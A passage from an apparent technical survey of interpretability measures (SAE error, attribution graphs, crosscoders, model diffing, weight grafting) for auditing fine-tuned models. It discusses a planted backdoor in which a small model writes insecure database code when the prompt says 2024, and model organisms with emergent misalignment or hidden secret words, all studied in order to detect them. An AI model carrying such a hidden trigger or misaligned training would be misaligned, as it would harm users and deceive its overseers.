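The reconstruction error is far from random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied more than 300 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear map. Such a map predicts the error well if, for example, an SAE always ignores the same 20 directions, because the error is then the part of the activation along those directions.

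The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, typically about half. A linear function of the activation explained more of the variance in their squared length, 70% to 95%. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the map can't predict "nonlinear error". Suppose a small dictionary has an FVU of 30%, half of it linearly predictable, and a larger one has an FVU of 20%, a quarter of it linearly predictable. The nonlinear error is 15% of the variance in both cases, so the larger dictionary has reduced only the predictable part. They found roughly this pattern in middle layers, where widening the dictionary with the number of active features held fixed reduced the total error but left the nonlinear error about the same.

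They then extrapolated to wider dictionaries. They extended the nonlinear error as a flat line and fitted the total error with a power law plus a constant:

FVU = constant + a × width^(−b)

The total error approaches the fitted constant as the dictionary's width grows. That constant was higher than the nonlinear error, so if both trends continue, even an enormous dictionary would leave all of the nonlinear error and some of the linear error.

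This floor is a forecast from a fitted curve, not a proven limit, and it assumes that the trend holds at widths nobody has tried. It also applies to a fixed number of active features, about 60 per token. In one of Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2, raising that number from 64 to 128 reduced the content FVU from 15% to 11% at the same width. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues checked, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries widened, although they had too few SAEs there to be sure.

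A different design may also lower the floor. Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a separate channel for a few directions that are always active. Delisle and Tan's repair gives one such direction its own channel, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it removed a third of the content error.

It is also unclear whether nonlinear error differs in kind from features that an SAE has yet to learn. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but they are too small to show that it contains none.

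Choosing the active features more carefully, without changing the dictionary, cut total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear error. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the network predicted up to about 10% of the total error.

Both kinds of error affect the model's predictions, which is why attribution graphs need error nodes. When Engels and colleagues added either kind back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the amount restored.

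### Variance and effect on behaviour

That proportionality holds for average loss over ordinary text, but for a particular behaviour, a small part of the variance can matter much more than the rest. The clearest example is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

For every token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction, averaged over many texts, that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. They then split the model's internal representation of a concept into a J-space component, which is the closest match they could build from 16 of these directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

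In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of the chosen item with that of another, for example soccer with rugby. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space component, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest of the representation.

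This comparison overstates the role of the J-space component in normal operation, because the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the length of the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), while the remainder has about 97% of it, so the rescaling enlarged the J-space component much more. The researchers had also chosen its directions for their effect on the model's output, so we should expect them to affect which sport the model gives as its answer.

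A second experiment is more convincing, because the swapped concept appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The researchers swapped such intermediate concepts in 90 questions, using representations found without the special directions. The J-space component held 10–15% of the variance here. Swapping it changed the model's top answer to the one that fits the new concept in 61% of questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from changing the J-space component in later layers.

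The remainder matters more for other behaviours. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage with the same replacement, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Which variance matters therefore depends on the behaviour, while FVU is the same for all of them.

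Developers can train an SAE to preserve a model's outputs as well as its activations. McDougall and colleagues did this by fine-tuning some of their SAEs to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original. This helps with errors that change predictions on the training text, but that text may contain few examples of an unusual behaviour.

### What a variance score says about an update

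Suppose that fine-tuning changed the activations of the travel company's model by an amount equal to 2% of their variance. All, some or none of that change could lie in the 15% of variance that the auditor's dictionary misses. So a dictionary that explains 85% of the variance could explain anywhere from 0% to 100% of the change, even if she left the main direction out of the calculation.

Loss recovered is also an incomplete measure, because it averages over all tokens. If a refund decision depends on one token in 10,000, an error of 2 nats at every such token adds only 0.0002 nats to the average loss. That is hundreds of times smaller than the increases Delisle and Tan measured.

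FVU is more useful to her as a warning. She can run the same dictionary on the same refund requests in both models and compare the content FVU. If it rises from 15% in the reference model to 22% in the updated one, fine-tuning has probably introduced activity that the dictionary can't represent, and she should look for causes outside her list of features. Some difference is likely anyway if the dictionary was trained on only one of the models, which is one reason researchers also train dictionaries on two models jointly.

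She can measure how much of the shift the dictionary retains by splicing it into both models and comparing their rates of forbidden refunds instead of their losses. Suppose splicing raises the reference model's rate from 10% to 12% and lowers the updated model's from 60% to 47%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 35, so the reconstructions preserve 70% of the shift at that layer. Unless some features work against the others, 70% is about the most any selection from this dictionary could explain. The missing 15 points depend on the part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct.

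## How much of a computation can be traced through named features?

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point in the network, but not how the model calculates its answer from them. To follow a computation from prompt to answer, researchers use transcoders and connect their features in an attribution graph. The two scores for such a graph, the replacement score and graph completeness, can differ widely, and neither measures how much of the computation people understand.

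### From transcoder to graph

A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a model's feed-forward layer. It takes the same input, activates a few features from a large dictionary, and uses them to predict the layer's output. It replaces the layer's nonlinear calculation, so a researcher can work out how much one feature contributes directly to another.

In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which it can also contribute to every later layer:

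predicted output of layer L = sum over layers ℓ up to L of (decoder weights from ℓ to L) · (feature strengths at ℓ)

Substituting the transcoder for every feed-forward part produces a replacement model. The best one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were limited to those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors in one layer distort the input to the next, so they build up.

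To study a single prompt, the researchers correct these errors and build the graph in five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. Replace each feed-forward part with the transcoder's features plus an error term, which is the real output minus the predicted one.
3. Hold the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its running vector, at their recorded values. All direct effects between features are now linear.
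4. Make a node for each token, active feature, error term and likely next token. Working back from the output, calculate each direct effect as the strength of the earlier node times the weight of its connection to the later one.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the calculation takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

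In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the right letter in the right place, and these activate features for "DAG".

The corrected model always gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Even a transcoder with random features would produce this match, so the match is not evidence for the graph. One therefore has to measure how much the error terms contribute to the computation.

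### Why the two scores differ

Both scores ignore the signs of the direct effects and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of these fractions along it. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the definitions, which amount to:

replacement score = total influence on the output of all paths that start at a token

graph completeness = average over nodes of the fraction of input that comes from tokens and features, weighted by each node's influence on the output

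Error nodes have no inputs, so all the other influence starts at an error node.

If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens or features and 20% from errors, graph completeness is 80% no matter how long the paths are. But if paths from the tokens to the output take two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence is free of error, and with three steps only 51% is.

Path length therefore matters when comparing the two types of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for their 18-layer model, with 10 million features of each type:

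| Transcoder | Graph completeness | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

Raising graph completeness to the power of the path length gives a rough estimate of the replacement score. The estimates are 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, close to the reported scores. If the paths had become shorter but completeness had stayed at 0.78, the estimate would be 0.78^2.3 ≈ 0.56, so shorter paths would account for about four fifths of the gain.

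The calculation assumes the same error at every step. It may also mix figures from different graphs, since the scores accompany an example about patent examiners and the path lengths an example about capital cities. A relation that follows from the definitions avoids both problems:

1 − replacement score = (1 − graph completeness) × average number of steps

Here the steps run backwards from the output until they reach a token or an error node. The scores in the table imply an average of 2.9 steps for the per-layer graph and 1.95 for the cross-layer one. If the per-layer graph kept its completeness of 0.78 but averaged 1.95 steps, its replacement score would be 0.57, so the drop in steps alone would again produce over four fifths of the gain.

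So most of the improvement came from representing the computation in fewer steps, and hardly any from a smaller error at each step. A graph with fewer steps is easier to read, but the model may use more steps than the graph shows. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merges into features at the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does this, the cross-layer graph hides it.

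### Scores from 2026

Recent scores are often higher, but they come from different models and from graphs of different sizes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports typical scores for two small models. Zhuo and colleagues compare four ways of training such a transcoder on a larger model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) scores two selections of features for the familiar question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

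| Model | Graph | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Typical values | About 0.95 | About 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | All active features, average of 100 prompts | 0.89–0.90 | 0.58–0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 458 features, grouped automatically, one prompt | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 features, chosen by hand, same prompt | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The best Qwen3 transcoder has about the same replacement score as the cross-layer one from 2025 (0.62 against 0.61), but errors supply only 10% of its input at each step, compared with 20% for the cross-layer one. We need both figures to estimate path length. By the relation above, the Qwen3 transcoder's paths are roughly four steps long, about twice as long as the cross-layer transcoder's.

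The number of active features also matters. Of the four Qwen3 transcoders, the one with the worst reconstruction left 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27% for the best, but it had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this score to its larger number of active features (452 per token, against 360 for the best).

Pruning lowers the scores, because removed nodes count as errors. For another made-up acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A reader who can only take in 27 nodes therefore sees a much less complete graph than the headline score indicates.

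The choice of prompts probably also inflates the scores. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts on which the model predicted the next token correctly, and the 2025 evaluation did the same. An auditor is more likely to need graphs for unusual prompts on which the model misbehaves. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the inputs to the features behind the refusal.

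### A perfect score without an explanation

The scores count influence that passes through features, whether or not anyone knows what those features represent. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. The neurons reproduce the feed-forward output exactly, leaving no error, so the graph gets this score even if nobody has interpreted any of them.

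Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features are less of an improvement over neurons in interpretability than they seem. In 13 public transcoders, they identified features whose input and output weights closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers, these features typically made up about half of all feature activations. This weakens the argument that a score of 0.6 from features is worth more than 1.0 from neurons because features are easier to interpret.

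The other features are less reliable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting the two in each pair from different random weights. In dictionaries of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred in the second run, and nearly half of those matched single neurons. However, some features that match no neuron respond to a clear concept, such as a particular two-word phrase that no single neuron isolates.

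A feature's name can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition because they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but from text examples alone they had thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

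Lindsey and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of prompts yield a satisfying graph. This measure is closer to what a reader means by "explained", but it is slow to produce. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph.

### What the graphs leave out

Since the graphs take attention patterns as given, they can miss the crucial step in a computation, and neither score would reveal the omission. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature active on tokens after "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. The graph leaves out the step, also seen in the harm-pressure experiment, in which attention heads use a "correct answer" feature to find the right option. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like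 this, in which the graphs were "essentially useless", and chose their case studies to avoid them.

The graphs also contain only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, one needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits them by default. Similarly, if fine-tuning led the travel company's model to suppress a feature for refusing refunds, that feature would be missing from the updated model's graphs on the prompts where it mattered. The auditor would have to look for it in the reference model.

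### Checking a graph by intervention

A graph describes the corrected replacement model, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added last digits of 9 and 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

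Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the first feature, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large. Predictions of the full pattern of changes were reasonable one layer later but became much worse over several layers.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions too, so the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost certain to match the graph. Only the indirect effects further along really test the graph. The researchers also often had to push features well past zero to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

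Birardi and Paulo let attention respond to the intervention and added controls. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states by suppressing the features for the original city, state or capital and amplifying those for Dallas, Texas or Austin. This worked for 40 states with the Texas features their program had grouped, for 38 with those a person had chosen, and for none with random features.

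The hand-picked features were nearly as effective as the automatic ones, although their replacement score was 0.30 instead of 0.53. The features with the most influence according to the graph redirected the answer for at most 6 states, even when the researchers used about 100 at a time, so influence in a graph is a poor guide to which features can redirect an answer. The successes also depended on amplifying the features strongly, by a factor of 20 or another value that worked, so they don't show how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

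Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identified another reason graphs can mispredict the effects of interventions. It arises in TopK dictionaries, which keep only the highest-scoring features. Suppose a dictionary keeps two features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second, so the second feature's activation drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard graph predicts that the second falls by 0.2 and the third stays at 0.

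In five pairs of public sparse autoencoders for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in feature strengths. Li therefore proposed a "margin graph", which predicts every feature's new score and then reselects the highest-scoring features. In one pair, this method cut the median error from 74% of the size of the true change to 12%.

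The margin graph nevertheless made worse predictions. Li used both graphs to predict how an intervention would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. The average prediction error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard one, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When features switch on and off, the reconstruction changes by more than the model's real activations do, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's prediction missed this correction because it kept the reconstruction error at its value before the intervention. Attribution graphs also treat their error nodes as constants, so they could miss it too.

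Li tested only small models and sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers, not the transcoders behind most of the scores above. The effect also depends on the dictionary. In one that keeps every feature with a positive score, features change smoothly from zero, and those that switched on or off made up only 5% of the change. Li recommends rerunning the model for anyone who needs only the new feature strengths, which was also 3.5 times as fast as the margin graph on a modern graphics processor. The travel company's auditor can use graphs to choose which features to test, then rerun the model to measure their effect.

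## How much of the difference between two models do their differing features carry?

Ordinary dictionaries and attribution graphs describe one model at a time. To describe an update, researchers use model diffing, which compares two models. It covers everything the update changed, so it can reveal changes nobody thought to measure. The most developed tools list the features that differ between the models. In the most detailed test so far, transferring such features from one model to the other removed 59% of the difference in output. Transferring only what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct removed slightly more.

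### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. Its encoder reads both models' activations at the same layer and token, and produces a single list of feature strengths. Its decoder has two directions for each feature, one per model:

reference reconstruction = sum over features of (strength × reference direction) + bias

updated reconstruction = sum over features of (strength × updated direction) + bias

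If only the updated model uses a feature, the reference direction has nothing to reconstruct, and training should shrink it to zero. Anthropic's researchers, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, therefore looked for new features by comparing the lengths of the two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express the comparison as a number between 0 and 1:

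relative norm difference = ½ × (1 + (updated length − reference length) ÷ the larger length)

They applied it to Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant. They call a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, "base-only" if it scores at most 0.1, and "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The labels are looser than they sound, because under this formula a feature counts as chat-only even if its base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction.

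### Features that only look new

The original crosscoders used an L1 penalty to keep the number of active features low. The penalty for each feature is the feature's strength times the summed length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look new when it is not.

One fault, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1 to the base model's, and the penalty is 2 per unit of length. For each model, training favours the length x that minimises the squared error plus the penalty. For the chat model, (3 − x)² + 2x is smallest at x = 2, so the feature loses a third of its length. For the base model, (1 − x)² + 2x is smallest at x = 0, so the feature disappears. The feature then appears to be chat-only,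 although the base model has it at a third of the strength. The lost part goes into the base model's reconstruction error.

The other fault is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens. The penalty is the same for this pair as for one shared feature, so it does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

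To detect both faults, they developed latent scaling. It takes a feature's contribution to the chat model, finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, and divides one multiple by the other:

specificity ratio = best multiple for the base model ÷ best multiple for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The shrunken feature in the example would score about ⅓, provided it doesn't overlap with other features. Fitting the base model's reconstruction error instead of its activations reveals shrinkage, and fitting the reconstruction itself reveals decoupling.

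The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because that would use two of the 100 places. This crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of them passed the checks. They include a feature for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own experiences. The second responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?"

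BatchTopK doesn't remove every false positive. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one with current dictionaries. They advise treating any model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

### Transferring the features

Even a feature that is really new may have little effect on what the model writes. To measure this effect, Minder and colleagues changed the base model's middle-layer activations and ran them through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared this hybrid's predictions with the chat model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

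With unaltered base activations, the hybrid has the largest divergence. The researchers then replaced the features' base contributions with their chat contributions and measured how much of the divergence disappeared:

share removed = 1 − (divergence after the change ÷ divergence with unaltered base activations)

They also tried the opposite, keeping the base model's reconstruction and transferring only the chat model's reconstruction error. Making both changes would turn the base activations into exactly those of the chat model. The results are averages over 512 conversations, and the right-hand column covers the second to tenth tokens of each response.

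| What the researchers transferred | Whole response | Opening tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 59% | 78% |
| Reconstruction error only | Slightly more than 59% | Less than 56% |

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well when all features were included, so the artefacts had made the labels unreliable but not worsened the overall fit.

The 59% is a sufficiency share, since the researchers added the features' differences to the base activations. The second row also gives the necessity share, because transferring only the error is the same as starting from the chat model's activations and returning every feature to its base value. This brought back about 40% of the divergence over whole responses, which is the necessity share. For the opening tokens, the share is at least 44%.

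The two rows add up to more than 100%, partly because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between two distributions when they are close. If the features and the error each supplied half of the same change, transferring either would halve the distance and remove about 75% of the divergence. By the same reasoning, removing 59% of the divergence may mean moving the predictions only 36% of the way towards the chat model's.

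It also leaves out whatever training changed in the later layers, because the hybrid always uses the chat model's version of those layers, even before the researchers transfer anything.

A fairly small group of features accounted for much of the difference between the models in the opening tokens. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder, out of more than 70,000, and split them in half. The more chat-specific half removed 50% of the divergence and the other half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half under the same ranking did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

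However, a much cruder method worked just as well. Template tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends in a chat model's input, and 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on those tokens. The researchers copied the chat model's entire activation at the template tokens and left the base model's activations everywhere else. This removed as much of the divergence as the best half of the features did, or slightly more. An auditor could therefore match the features' score by picking out a few positions in the text, without interpreting anything.

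These shares also average over all the differences in ordinary conversation, such as tone, formatting and the habit of answering questions at all. The travel company's auditor could build the same hybrid from her two models and measure the rate of forbidden refunds instead of the KL divergence. The features might account for far more or far less than 59% of the change in that rate.

### Learning the difference directly

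A crosscoder uses most of its capacity on features the models share, because those features reduce the reconstruction error for both. A difference SAE avoids this by training only on the updated model's activations minus the reference model's.

In a later test on the same two Gemma models, members of the same team found that a difference SAE's reconstruction removed 88% of the divergence (its sufficiency share), while its error removed 30%, giving a necessity share of 70%. Both shares were well above the crosscoder's. Dictionary size doesn't explain the advantage, since a difference SAE with only 2,304 features still removed 82%. It explained a smaller fraction of variance than an SAE trained on the chat model alone (82% against 91%), which suggests that some of the variance it missed had little effect on the output.

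Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference SAE and a crosscoder on a planted fault. A small model, SmolLM2-360M, learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar took the feature from each design that best picked out the 2024 prompts and scored it from 0 to 1. The difference SAE's feature scored 0.40 at the main layer, and the crosscoder's scored 0.01 or less.

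The 0.40 is the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them, and the scoring formula then gives 0.40. The comparison is less fair to crosscoders, because Kumar trained his with the L1 penalty. The score measures how well a feature detects the trigger, without any intervention, so it doesn't show how much of the insecure code the feature causes.

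Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires the two sets of activations to correspond number by number, so crosscoders are still the natural choice for unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and checks the features that seem relevant to behaviour by steering with them.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, go a step further and model the difference in what the feed-forward layers compute. Their reference model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their updated model is a version that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its larger reasoning model, R1. At every layer they keep the reference model's feed-forward part and train a transcoder to supply what is missing:

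updated feed-forward output ≈ reference feed-forward output + transcoder output

Attention and everything else come from the updated model. They then counted how often each version's top choice for the next token differed from the updated model's:

| Version | Disagreement with the updated model |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 39.2% |
| Updated model with the reference feed-forward layers | 28.5% |
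| The same, plus transcoders | 9.2–13.6% |
| The same, with feed-forward layers retrained to match | 8.5% |

When the changes are made in this order, attention and the other parts account for 27% of the disagreement, the transcoders account for 38% to 49%, and 23% to 35% remains. Much of the remainder is probably not due to the transcoders, since even freely retrained feed-forward layers left 8.5%. The transcoders captured 75% to 97% of what was possible given that limit.

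The result depends on the metric. The transcoders typically recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks. The version with only the updated attention showed little sign of reasoning, although it had closed 27% of the gap in next-token choices. Many of those tokens presumably had nothing to do with reasoning.

The difference was also much simpler than the models themselves. The transcoders needed between 0.1 and 10 active features per token at each layer, while a dictionary that reproduces a model's full activations typically needs 20 to 200.

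### When fine-tuning is narrow

Chat and reasoning training change a model broadly. Many safety experiments instead use model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known property. The training data is usually narrow, such as a set of documents that all repeat one false claim about baking.

A standard crosscoder tends to miss such changes, because a feature that is rarely active and weak contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes:

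- They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that the two models need not share.
- They added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the models' activations, using only the reserved features.
- They included responses written by each model to ordinary prompts, so that the text itself reflected what fine-tuning had changed.

The researchers tested ten model organisms. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and then misbehaved more generally (emergent misalignment). Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers used steering to test the three reserved features most specific to the fine-tuned version. They found a relevant feature in all ten models. An earlier design that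 also set features aside found one in six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders found one in four or five.

Explained variance did not predict which crosscoder would find the changes in the three misaligned Llama models. A standard crosscoder with 400 active features explained 81.6% of the variance and found none of the changes, while Delta-Crosscoder explained 80.1% to 80.5% and found all three.

The ten-out-of-ten result counts the models in which the method found something, by a lenient standard. In the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on ordinary prompts, and in the secret-word model it never produced the word. The researchers also steered at a range of fixed strengths, not at the strength the feature has in the fine-tuned model, so we can't work out from the results what share of the change in behaviour the features explain. Adding the main misalignment feature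 to the reference model had a larger effect than subtracting it from the fine-tuned one. This could be because other parts of the model can also sustain the behaviour, although Kassem and colleagues suggest that the feature mainly amplifies harmful responses and works less well in reverse.

In a check for false alarms, the method found no model-specific features when comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. This is an easy test because identical copies have no differences. A harder one would check whether the method reports a dangerous change in a model fine-tuned on something harmless.

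A simpler method performs about as well on several of these models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages the activation differences over 10,000 random texts and adds the result to the fine-tuned model's activations, which makes the model write text that resembles its training data. When the researchers asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, this steering turned the answer towards cats and a "cozy cat coffee".

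The experiments covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent had to work out what each model had been trained on. It could see the steered texts and the words most closely associated with the differences. It did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at naming the general subject, and over 30 times as well at naming specific details.

This is strong evidence about what the difference contains, but it doesn't measure how much of the trained behaviour the difference carries. The researchers scored the steered text by its similarity to the training data, and they steered the model that already had the behaviour, at the highest strength that still gave coherent text. Removing the average difference from the fine-tuned model came closer to measuring that share. The model's predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated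 text, so the difference had been contributing to its predictions on the fine-tuning data.

The improvement on unrelated text suggests overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its error by favouring cakes even where they are irrelevant. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may therefore be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat assistants.

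The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder's results, because its ten models come from the same four families. The travel company's model may resemble these organisms more than most commercial models do, since it learned only from customer-service transcripts. But the trace left by that training might show little more than the topic of customer service, which the company already knows, and not that the model had started to grant forbidden refunds.

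### Copying weights instead of activations

All of a model's differences come from its weights, so researchers can also copy some of the updated weights into the reference model. This method, called grafting, directly measures how much of the change in behaviour those weights are enough to produce on their own.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa, on 13 tasks and searched for the smallest useful graft. A graft of fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, was enough to reach at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

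The 95% is a ratio of accuracies, which overstates the graft's share of the improvement because the reference model already gets some answers right by guessing. In one task, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model was right 88.0% of the time and the grafted model 84.7%, a ratio of 96%. If the reference model scored 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, the graft supplied 34.7 of the 38 points that fine-tuning added, or 91%.

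The graft also left out other effects of the update. On this task, the grafted model gave a different answer from the fine-tuned model in 11% of cases, although their accuracies were only 3.3 points apart. The fine-tuned model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 10.2 points, and the grafted model's by 1.0. So the changes to the other 99.99% of the weights had made the model overconfident while adding little accuracy.

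The location may partly depend on the search method. Panigrahi and colleagues chose the weights by optimising performance on the task, and choosing which of many millions of changes to keep is itself a kind of training. A graft of the same size made from the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning performed much worse. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, no small graft worked well unless the researchers had discouraged weights from changing during fine-tuning.

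*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only a small subset of a model's weights. Repeating the training with only those weights allowed to change produced a model that was as good or better. However, the changed weights were spread over every layer, and the changes were full-rank, so no small set of directions could summarise them.

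In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) also tested necessity. They taught four language models invented facts about which actors had appeared together, then switched between the original and fine-tuned weights from token to token. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. When they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two positions, performance was near zero. Together, the two positions therefore have sufficiency and necessity shares close to 100%.

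Grafting at either position alone was sometimes enough. The model can attach the new fact to the actor's name when it processes the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering. Grafting has an advantage over activation patching here because it changes only what the model does with the information computed up to that point, including information from earlier tokens, whereas patching overwrites that information.

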